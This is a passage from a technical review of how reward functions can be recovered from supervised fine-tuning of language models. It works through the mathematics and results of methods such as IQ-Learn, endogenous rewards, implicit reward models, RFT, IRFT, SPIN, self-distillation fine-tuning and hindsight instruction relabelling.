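A language model converts its logits into probabilities with the same formula, so its logits can serve as Q. Without a penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises the following quantity for a demonstration whose states run from s₀ (the prompt) to s_H (the finished answer):

sum over tokens of [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

Replacing Q(s_t, a_t) with log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) makes the intermediate values cancel. The value of a finished answer is zero, so only the sum of log π(a_t | s_t) remains. Maximising it is the same as minimising the SFT loss. The equivalence is exact if there is no discounting of later tokens and no penalty on the reward. The authors call the second condition a linear conjugate. The reward for a token is then

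r(s_t, a_t) = log π(a_t | s_t) + V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})

The last two terms form a shaping term, which SFT does not determine. Logits of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102 and 100, but the value V is 100 higher for the second pair. SFT's loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both pairs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves the same point for IQ-Learn, where shifting Q by any amount that depends only on the state leaves the main terms of the objective unchanged. A penalty on the reward can select one version, but the lecture note attributes that choice to the penalty, since the data do not identify the true reward.

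### Does the error bound apply to SFT?

Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that an accurate policy yields an accurate reward. The proof needs a strongly convex penalty on the reward, one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. If μ measures the minimum curvature, then

reward error ≤ policy error / μ

A policy error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.1 when μ = 1, but 10 when μ = 0.01.

This result cannot be combined with the equivalence to SFT. IQ-Learn builds its penalty from g(r) = r − φ(r), where φ is a concave function the developer chooses. The equivalence requires φ(r) = r, which makes the penalty zero for every reward. The penalty then has no curvature, so μ = 0 and the bound is infinite. *IQ-Learn* pairs this choice of φ with a restricted set of rewards, and Wang and colleagues' derivation is missing a similar restriction.

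Even with a strongly convex penalty, the proof has another problem, because it assumes that the optimal policy matches the expert exactly. Under that assumption, the recovered reward must be the one with the smallest penalty, whatever the expert did. If the penalty is the square of the reward, the recovered reward is zero everywhere, which explains only an expert who writes as randomly as possible. Comparing the policy with the penalised optimum instead of the expert would repair the proof, but the bound would still require μ to be above zero.

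A further guarantee concerns training on the recovered reward. Li, Vu and colleagues show that

gain in true reward ≥ gain in recovered reward − 2H × largest error on any token

where H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. With an error of 0.01, the amount subtracted is 2 for 100 tokens and 20 for 1,000. A fixed gain in the recovered reward therefore guarantees less as answers get longer. Put another way, the average gain per token must be more than twice the largest error. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward, and one badly scored token is enough to break it.

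In practice, the team does not use log π alone as the reward. Log probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, which favours short answers. The team instead subtracts the log probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

token reward = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

The shaping argument applies to log π_SFT but not to this difference, because the subtracted term depends on the token as well as the state. Suppose token A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in the second half of training and token B's rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The final model still prefers A, but the reward is −0.13 for A and 0.41 for B. The reward measures what changed in the second half of SFT, which Li, Vu and colleagues describe as the competence gained over that period. They use it in a training algorithm called Dense-Path REINFORCE.

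### A reward in any next-token predictor

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, published the same reading of logits as Q four months earlier and applied it more widely. Pretraining uses the same loss as SFT, so they argue that every model trained to predict the next token contains an "endogenous reward". Over a complete answer, the value terms cancel and the reward is

α log π(y | x) + V(x)

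where α is a positive constant that plays the role of β. V(x) is the same for all answers to prompt x, so the endogenous reward ranks complete answers simply by how probable the model finds them.

For SFT on good demonstrations, the recovered reward may be a reasonable measure of quality. For pretraining, the "expert" is everyone who wrote the training text, and the theory assumes that their writing was near optimal for the reward the developer wants. Li, Xu and colleagues accept that an answer common in the training data will receive a higher reward, and they warn that a model could reward its own biases and factual errors.

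Since many rewards fit the same policy, their theorem concerns only comparisons between answers. It limits the gap between the true probability that one answer is preferred and the probability that the endogenous reward predicts:

gap ≤ αHε / 2

Here ε is the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log probabilities for any token. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.5 for answers of 100 tokens, so a preference that is truly 75% could appear as 25%. At 200 tokens the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem also rules out nothing if the model gives a positive probability to a token the expert would never write, because ε is then infinite.

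### How well do these rewards rank answers?

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 50%. In the hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
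| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative Verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

Skywork and Nemotron are explicit reward models. Generative Verifier prompts the same Qwen model to judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The endogenous reward needed no reward training, and its average is as high as those of the explicit models, though its 0.1-point lead over Skywork is too small to be meaningful. Its advantage comes mainly from chat. Both explicit models did better on maths and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. On hard pairs, the endogenous reward did no better than guessing.

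The test also departs from the theory, which weights all token rewards equally. On RM-Bench, the team multiplied the weight by 0.93 for each successive token, down to a minimum of 0.03. The tenth token therefore counts about half as much as the first, and tokens from the fiftieth onwards count 3% as much. With unequal weights, the value terms no longer cancel, so the score depends on the arbitrary level of the logits. The results show that this scoring rule works fairly well on chat, but they do not test the theorem. They also do not isolate what demonstrations teach, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been through preference training.

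The endogenous reward depends on the standard described in the prompt, so the model has no single built-in ranking of answers. Li, Xu and colleagues gave the model four system prompts, each describing a professional domain, and tested each version on preferences from all four domains. The academic version scored 76.9% on academic preferences and 52.6% on entertainment preferences. The entertainment version scored 72.1% on entertainment preferences and 30.4% on academic preferences.

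Wang and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that logits measure the quality of a partial answer. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3-8B, each on a separate part of a chat dataset, then used each model's logits to estimate V after every step of solutions to 500 mathematics problems. The four models ranked the steps almost identically. Their rankings also correlated positively with those of two other models, one of which came from a different pretrained model. This agreement shows that the estimates are stable, but they could reflect how predictable a step is rather than whether it is correct.

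Li, Vu and colleagues illustrate token rewards with a question about overtime pay. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much after that, and she works 45 hours. In the correct answer, her overtime pay is 5 × 1.2 × $10 = $60 and her total is $460. The researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2, which made the overtime $110 and the total $510. The reward, computed with a fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and its halfway checkpoint, dropped at the first digit of 2.2 and changed little elsewhere.

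The reward was lowest on the mistaken token, 2.2, but the question contains the number 1.2, so a model that had only learned to copy numbers from a question would also give 2.2 a low probability. A harder test would use plausible errors and count how often the lowest reward falls on the mistake.

Later work questions whether probability is a good measure of quality. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, argue that endogenous rewards measure how likely a chain of reasoning is rather than whether it is valid. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" in open-ended writing. If the reward is log π, a token with probability 0.9 scores −0.1 and one with probability 0.01 scores −4.6, even if the less likely token is the better choice. Both papers propose replacements for the endogenous reward, which is a reason to stress its faults, but the arithmetic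 supports their criticism.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained on preference pairs, so its results do not directly measure rewards recovered from demonstrations. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The explicit model computes its score by applying a small added layer, called a reward head, to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The implicit model's score is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

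In a controlled test, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

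Razin and colleagues trace this to how each model learns. An explicit model raises its score for any answer whose internal representation resembles that of a preferred answer, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. An implicit model raises the probability of the particular tokens in the preferred answer, which can lower the probability of other tokens that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed representations, they prove that an implicit model never learns to rank two tokens that were absent from training, so its accuracy on them stays at 50%.

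They also ruled out the explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it could not write a single correct route. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of a route's probability after training to its probability before, so a correct route can score well even if its probability only rises from one in a billion to three in a billion.

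The team then used six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and larger sets of preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
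| RewardMATH | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did about 10 points better when trained on chat and tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the second result for later work to explain.

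The same mechanism can affect a reward recovered from SFT. Suppose a demonstration answers the question about France's capital with "Paris". Before training, the model's probabilities for the first token are 0.50 for "Paris", 0.40 for "The" (as in "The capital is Paris") and 0.05 for "Lyon". SFT lowers the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it lowers "The" more than "Lyon". If simple updates to the logits raise "Paris" to 0.80, "The" falls to about 0.14 and "Lyon" to about 0.03. The log ratios are 0.47 for "Paris", −1.05 for "The" and −0.51 for "Lyon". If the probabilities of later tokens don't change, the log-ratio reward ranks "Lyon" above "The capital is Paris". Ranking by log π alone would put "The" above "Lyon" at the first token, but each extra word would then lower the correct sentence's score.

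## Does training on the recovered reward improve a model?

Training a model on the exact log-ratio reward recovered from SFT gives back the SFT model, so that reward alone cannot improve it. Every method with reported gains either pushes further in the direction SFT was already taking, contrasts the demonstrations with the model's own answers, or gets the reward from a separate model or from a prompt that contains the demonstration. Average scores on standard benchmarks typically rise by one to three points, but the gains can look much larger when an AI model compares the answers.

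The leading explanation for such gains is that judging an answer can be easier to learn than writing one. The main experiments supporting this explanation used preference pairs, so it is less certain for demonstrations.

### Why the exact reward changes nothing

The recovered reward for an answer is β log [π_SFT(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Any model is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward, so optimizing the RLHF objective with this reward and the same β and reference model gives back the SFT model.

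Weakening the penalty from β to β/2 makes the best policy proportional to π_SFT² / π_ref instead. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each and the SFT model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the new policy gives them about 0.84 and 0.16. This helps if SFT was moving towards better answers and stopped too early, but does harm if both answers are good and experts choose the second one 30% of the time.

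Li, Vu and colleagues' Dense-Path REINFORCE extrapolates in a similar way, because its token rewards measure how token probabilities changed in the second half of SFT. In the earlier example, token B's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.3 over that period. With a KL penalty that holds the policy near the SFT model, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.56 at β = 0.5. The second policy prefers B, although neither checkpoint did.

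### Reward-learning fine-tuning

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, learn a reward and a policy together. They state the task as a problem with two levels:

- Upper level: choose the reward r that maximises the average of log π_r(y | x) over the demonstrations.
- Lower level: π_r is the policy that maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The upper level is the SFT objective, except that the developer adjusts a reward instead of adjusting the policy directly. Solving one optimisation problem inside another is expensive, but this one simplifies:

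1. The lower level has the solution derived earlier, π_r(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z.
2. Apart from a constant, the upper level therefore maximises the average of r(y) / β over demonstrations, minus log Z.
3. log Z is the highest value that any policy can reach on the average of r(ỹ) / β minus KL(π ‖ π_ref), where ỹ is an answer from that policy.
4. Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum. The problem becomes

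maximum over r, minimum over π, of the average of [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)] / β + KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is trained to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, and the policy is trained to close the gap without moving far from the reference model. Training the reward this way resembles reward training in RLHF, with demonstrations as the preferred answers and the policy's answers as the rejected ones. No person has compared the two, so the method assumes that the demonstration is better.

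Each round of reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) samples answers from the current policy, updates a separate reward model to widen the gap between its scores for the demonstrations and for those answers, and then trains the policy on the new reward with reinforcement learning. Because RFT uses two models, it needs about as many computing resources as RLHF. In their experiments, Li, Li and colleagues ran only one round, training the reward model on the whole dataset before they trained the policy.

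### Why the method looks softer than SFT

Li, Li and colleagues argue that their method is less extreme than SFT and illustrate this with three possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and the only demonstration is the third answer. SFT raises the third answer's probability to 1. In the two-level problem they restrict the reward to values between 0 and R, so the best choice is R for the third answer and 0 for the others. The third answer's probability is then

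e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β))

and each of the others has a probability of 1 / (2 + e^(R/β)). (The paper prints twice this value for the other two, which would make the three probabilities add up to more than 1.)

| R/β | Demonstrated answer | Each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

With R/β = 2, the demonstrated answer gets probability 0.79 instead of 1. The last row shows that the difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without that limit, every distribution is the best policy for some reward, so the upper level picks the reward whose policy matches the demonstrations, as the SFT policy does. SFT would give the same 0.79 if its log ratios had the same limit.

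Neither RFT nor the version below explicitly includes this limit. In practice, stopping after a few passes through the data has to serve as the limit, and a developer can stop ordinary SFT early too.

### IRFT and the term that averages zero

Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) avoids the separate reward model. It replaces r with β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which turns the two-level problem into training a single model with this gradient:

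average over demonstrations of ∇log π(y | x) − average over the model's own answers of ∇log π(ỹ | x)

The left-hand term is the SFT step. The other appears to push the model away from its own answers, but if those answers come from the current model, its average is zero:

average of ∇log π(ỹ | x) = sum of π(ỹ | x) × ∇π(ỹ | x) / π(ỹ | x) = sum of ∇π(ỹ | x) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. An A sample has a gradient of 0.3 on A's logit and a B sample has a gradient of −0.7, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Fresh samples from the model therefore add noise but don't change the expected SFT step. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for a closely related method, whatever the model's architecture.

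Any systematic difference from SFT must come from using samples from an older version of the model, or from a different loss. IRFT uses both. It samples answers at the start of each round and reuses them for many updates. If the older model gave answer A a probability of 0.5 and experts choose A 70% of the time, the pull on A's logit is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It stays at 0.2 even after the current model reaches 0.7, when the SFT pull would be zero.

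Li, Li and colleagues apply a logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)), to stop such differences from growing without limit. Here t is the demonstration's log ratio minus the sampled answer's. The loss weights each pair's gradient by 1 / (1 + e^t), which is 0.5 when t = 0 and 0.12 when t = 2, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute less to the update.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method, also uses this combination of older samples and a logistic loss. Its developers motivated it as a game between the current model and its previous version. SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the previous model's answer as the rejected one. Li, Li and colleagues show that IRFT with one round of sampling is SPIN's first iteration. With more rounds, IRFT samples new answers more often than SPIN does.

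The logistic loss does not necessarily aim at the experts' distribution. When the reference model is also the one that wrote the rejected answers, the loss is lowest for a policy proportional to

π_old(y) × [π_E(y) / π_old(y)]^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is the experts' distribution, as in SFT. With β = 0.5 and the numbers above, A's probability would rise to about 0.84, past the experts' 0.7, and another full round would return it to 0.5. Li, Li and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the overshoot larger. Their very small training steps kept the model well short of this target, but the calculation shows why SPIN can go wrong over several rounds.

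Generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL) also contrasts demonstrations with a model's own answers, but allows a wider choice of classification losses. Li, Vu and colleagues compared Dense-Path REINFORCE with SFT, SPIN and GSIL, and reported that Dense-Path REINFORCE consistently improved on the SFT models in instruction-following tests. The extrapolation described above could explain these gains, so they do not show that the token rewards identify good tokens.

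### What RFT and IRFT achieved in 2024

The RFT and IRFT experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used small models from 2023 and 2024. For RFT, Li, Li and colleagues started with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of paired chatbot replies labelled by which one people preferred. They first ran SFT on the preferred replies, then used an existing reward model to select the 10,000 highest-scoring replies. RFT on this selection earned higher scores than further SFT on the same data. But they used the same reward model to select the data and score the results, so the scores cannot establish whether people would have preferred the new replies.

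A separate test compared the probabilities that the models gave to preferred and rejected replies in held-out pairs. None of the models had seen rejected replies in training. RFT and IRFT gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one, while SFT did the opposite. The test used the log probability of the whole reply, which falls as replies get longer, so differences in length may explain part of the result.

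For IRFT, the team continued training Zephyr-7B, a chat model that had already been through SFT on the same family of data. The Open LLM Leaderboard average covers six tests of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. The table gives scores in per cent after four passes through the data:

| Model | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.48 | 34.07 | 31.92 | 58.86 |
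| SPIN, 2 rounds | 61.02 | 36.56 | 35.56 | 57.82 |
| IRFT, 10 rounds | 61.03 | 36.84 | 34.34 | 57.72 |

IRFT gained about 1.5 points, but sampling five times as often as SPIN does added only 0.01 points. In a smaller experiment that trained only a small set of added parameters, the average was 59.86 after more SFT, 60.13 after SPIN and 60.87 after IRFT. This comparison is fairer because all three had extra training, and IRFT scored about one point higher than SFT.

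The same experiment tested the log-ratio reward directly. On preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which the models had not trained on, the SFT model's reward picked the preferred answer 42.6% of the time, worse than guessing. SPIN's reward reached 42.8% and IRFT's 55.6%. The SFT result gives little support to the idea that training on demonstrations alone is enough to make a model's probabilities a useful reward.

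### Choosing what the reward model compares

A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from a model's own answers may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, point out that when GPT-4 writes the demonstrations, its choice of verbs or formatting may be enough to identify them. A policy trained on this reward could then score well by copying GPT-4's style.

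To address this, they leave the demonstrations out of reward training. They run SFT first, then train the reward model to score the SFT model's answers above those of the model before SFT. Both sets of answers come from closely related models, so differences in style should matter less. A perfect classifier trained this way would output log [π_SFT(y | x) / π_0(y | x)], where π_0 is the model before SFT. This is the same log-ratio reward, but a separate network estimates it from whole answers.

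Sun and van der Schaar did not train a policy on the reward in their main comparison. They sampled several answers from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. They used GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the results for answers selected with their reward, in per cent:

| Task | Compared with | Win | Tie | Lose |
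|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | SFT model, no selection | 67.7 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Harmlessness | Selection by a preference-trained reward | 42.2 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
| Helpfulness | SFT model, no selection | 93.2 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Helpfulness | Selection by a preference-trained reward | 31.8 | 29.8 | 38.3 |

Selecting outputs with the recovered reward helped a great deal, and the reward performed about as well as one trained on human preference pairs. This is stronger evidence that the reward can rank outputs than that training on it improves a model. GPT-4 both generated the demonstrations and evaluated the results, so the evaluation measured how well small models had learned to imitate GPT-4.

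In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternate between updating a separate reward model and training the policy on its scores. In each round, they update the reward model on pairs that treat demonstrations as preferred and the current policy's answers as rejected. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise online posts from 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after the extra rounds. The reward model also got better at predicting human preferences it had not been trained on.

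The other experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. MT-Bench uses an AI judge to score conversations out of 10, and RewardBench measures how often a reward picks the better of two answers:

| Model | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 60.03 | 5.37 | 55.91 | 62.15 |
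| SPIN, round 2 | 59.84 | 3.29 | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| Separate reward, round 1 | 61.73 | 6.33 | 68.45 | 50.16 |
| Separate reward, round 2 | 62.76 | 6.60 | 69.78 | 48.92 |

The separate reward model did much better than SPIN's implicit reward, consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards often generalise worse. SPIN scored 6.16 on MT-Bench after its first round and collapsed in the second. Overshooting could have caused the collapse, but Zeng and colleagues point to a known instability of training on preference pairs that the current model did not write.

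The reward model's accuracy on safety fell from 62% to 49%, about the level of guessing, while its overall average rose by 14 points. Safety accuracy possibly fell because general conversations contain few good refusals, so the reward model had little chance to learn when refusing is the better answer. A policy trained on this reward would get no reliable guidance about harmful requests, and neither MT-Bench nor the leaderboard was designed to detect this problem.

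### Changing SFT without sampling

Sampling answers is slow, and Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid it. They rewrote IQ-Learn, the method behind the token rewards described earlier, as the SFT loss plus a penalty:

loss per token = −log π(a | s) + λ × [log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

Here γ discounts later tokens. The expression in square brackets is the token reward, so the penalty discourages large rewards. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary SFT. The penalty depends on the level of the logits, which SFT leaves arbitrary, and it links each token to the value of the text that follows.

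The team fine-tuned T5 and PaLM 2, both older Google models, on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Accuracy and overlap with reference answers improved slightly, while variety in answers to the same prompt improved more clearly. The penalty also prevented the overfitting that SFT showed on small datasets. For the smallest T5 model tested, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT. Sampling would have added more than 400 milliseconds.

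Wulfmeier and colleagues also measured whether the recovered reward tracked quality, using a version that did sample some of the model's own answers. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put answers in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The reward had a correlation of 0.64 with word overlap between the answer and a human-written summary on summarization, and 0.17 with correctness on mathematics. For a reward taken from plain SFT, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.02. The SFT reward contains an arbitrary term for each prompt, and these correlations pool answers to different prompts, so it could rank two answers to the same prompt better than these figures suggest.

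A much simpler change is to lower the learning rate for SFT, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues recommended. They did this with a Mistral model and then ran the usual preference training. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a fixed model, rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. They also reported gains from SFT losses based on other f-divergences, in which the KL penalty does not cancel.

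The learning-rate result is useful to anyone preparing a model for preference training, but it doesn't involve training on a recovered reward. Large steps can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, which would explain the gain from smaller steps without any theory of implicit rewards.

### Why could a reward from the same data help?

A reward model can contain no more information about what people want than its training data, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues show that, for preference pairs, learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as training on the pairs directly, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the best solution in each case.

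Experiments don't support this. Swamy and colleagues used offline and online DPO to train Pythia models to summarise posts. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. The online version first trained a reward model on those pairs, then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. Both versions started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. The online version performed clearly better, and it could also improve a model that had already finished offline training, with no new human data.

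Their explanation is that checking can be simpler than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it crosses a wall and whether it reaches the exit, while finding a route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited dataset may be enough to learn a good checker but not a good generator. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a good generator, since it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward.

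Swamy and colleagues tested this against several alternatives:

- If the benefit came from having more samples to train on, extra prompts should help. Nearly three times as many made almost no difference.
- If checking summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. One much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at selecting the best of several summaries.
- If generating is made as easy as checking, the advantage should vanish. For two-word summaries, the online version gained about one percentage point at most.
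- If checking is made as hard as generating, the advantage should also vanish. The team replaced the judge with a score for word overlap with a particular human summary, so that a perfect checker would have to know that summary. The online version gained nothing.

The last two results are the most persuasive because the explanation predicted when the method would fail. However, they are limited to preference pairs, one type of task and fairly small models. With demonstrations, a reward model learns to distinguish an expert's answers from the model's own, and the simplest way to do so may be by length or formatting. In that case, an easily learned checker is a disadvantage, as Sun and van der Schaar feared. The explanation applies to demonstrations only where the simplest difference between the two sets of answers is also a difference in quality.

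An older argument for reinforcement learning is that a learner can become able to recover from mistakes by practising on its own attempts. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies directly to language models, which cannot delete a token once written. Wulfmeier and colleagues give the same reason for the small difference in accuracy between their sampling and non-sampling versions.

### Putting the demonstration in the prompt

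Language models can often learn from an example in the prompt without any change to their parameters. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability as a source of reward. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees the question x and a demonstration c, with an instruction to answer in its own way. The student sees only the question. The student writes an answer y, which has the reward

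r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

The reward is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the answer more likely. Suppose the demonstration answers the question about France's capital with "Paris", and the student writes "The capital is Paris". If the teacher gives that sentence a probability of 0.45 and the student gives it 0.30, the reward is 0.41. If the student gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward is −3.9. A correct answer can therefore earn a positive reward even when its wording differs from the demonstration, but the log-ratio reward from SFT may not give it one.

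The formula follows from the log-ratio reward if the teacher approximates the best policy for the task. Following the policy gradient for this reward is the same as reducing KL(student ‖ teacher), so training moves the student towards the teacher, not back towards an SFT model. However, Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with KL(teacher ‖ student), which still trains on the student's own answers but is not exactly the reward maximisation they derive.

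To check the assumption about the teacher, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct requests that required choosing the right software tool. It solved 42% without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration contained the correct choice, so copying could explain the perfect score, but the reasoning was also sound in all 50 answers they read. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

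The team then taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly after SFT and 89% after SDFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 80% after SFT and 98% after SDFT. On three new skills, SDFT also outperformed SFT and DFT while preserving more of the model's general ability.

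A medical test shows the contrast with copying most clearly. The demonstrations contained answers but no reasoning, and the model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, normally reasons at length before it answers:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| After SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| After SDFT | 43.7 | 4,180 |

SFT taught the model to write short answers like those in the data, and accuracy fell. With SDFT, the model learned the content of the demonstrations but kept most of its reasoning. Training on a fixed set of teacher-written answers did better than ordinary SFT on the tool task but worse than SDFT, so part of SDFT's gain came from using the student's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute that part to the student learning to handle its own mistakes, the explanation that Swamy and colleagues doubt.

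How well SDFT works depends on how well the model can use an example. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) includes this dependence in a simplified mathematical model, as a number between 0 and 1 for how far the added context alone moves the language model towards the desired behaviour. When this number is 0, the teacher starts with no advantage over the student, so the reward is zero for every answer.

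SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for a teacher whose prompt includes a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases. SDFT was also poor at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step, because a single example in the prompt did not change the teacher's behaviour enough. This is a serious limit for alignment, where the aim may be a behaviour that the model rarely shows even when a prompt demonstrates it.

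## How is an instruction relabelled once the answer is known?

The simplest method checks the answer and swaps one fixed instruction for another. In Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), by Zhang and colleagues, a request for a correct answer becomes a request for a wrong one if the model answered wrongly. On 12 reasoning tasks, HIR did better than training on only the model's correct answers, but its lead over ordinary SFT comes from two of the tasks.

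Instructions in later methods describe the answer more closely. In instruction backtranslation, a model writes a whole instruction to fit an existing passage, such as part of a web page.

### One round of HIR

Each round has a sampling stage and a training stage:

1. The model receives a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples answers at a temperature of 1, so it also tries answers that it considers less likely.
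2. A script compares each final answer with the answer key.
3. If the answer is right, the script keeps the instruction. If it is wrong, the script changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
4. The model trains on all the resulting pairs with the SFT loss and two extra terms. It makes ten passes through them before the next round.

One of the tasks asks how many fruits there are in a list of six fruits and three musical instruments. Suppose the model gives the answer 9 a probability of 0.40 and the answer 6 a probability of 0.25, and that it samples four answers:

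| Sampled answer | Check | Instruction used in training | Kept by filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer | No |
| 6 | Right | Generate a correct answer | Yes |
| 5 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer | No |
| 9 | Wrong | Generate a wrong answer | No |

HIR trains on all four pairs, while filtering trains only on the second. The difference is largest on hard questions. If a model answers a question correctly 7% of the time, it gets all four answers wrong 75% of the time, and filtering then has nothing to train on for that question. After training, users always ask for a correct answer.

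### What can the wrong answers teach?

The SFT loss alone does not explain why training on the three wrong answers should help. This training makes "9" more likely after a request for a wrong answer, which no user will make. If the model stored its answers to each prompt separately, its response to a request for a correct answer would not change. A real network uses the same parameters for both prompts, which also share most of their wording, so training on "9" could even make it more likely under both until the model learns to tell the instructions apart.

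The contrastive loss addresses this directly. For an answer o, it is

contrastive loss = −log [P(o | its own prompt) / sum of P(o | prompt) over all prompts in the batch]

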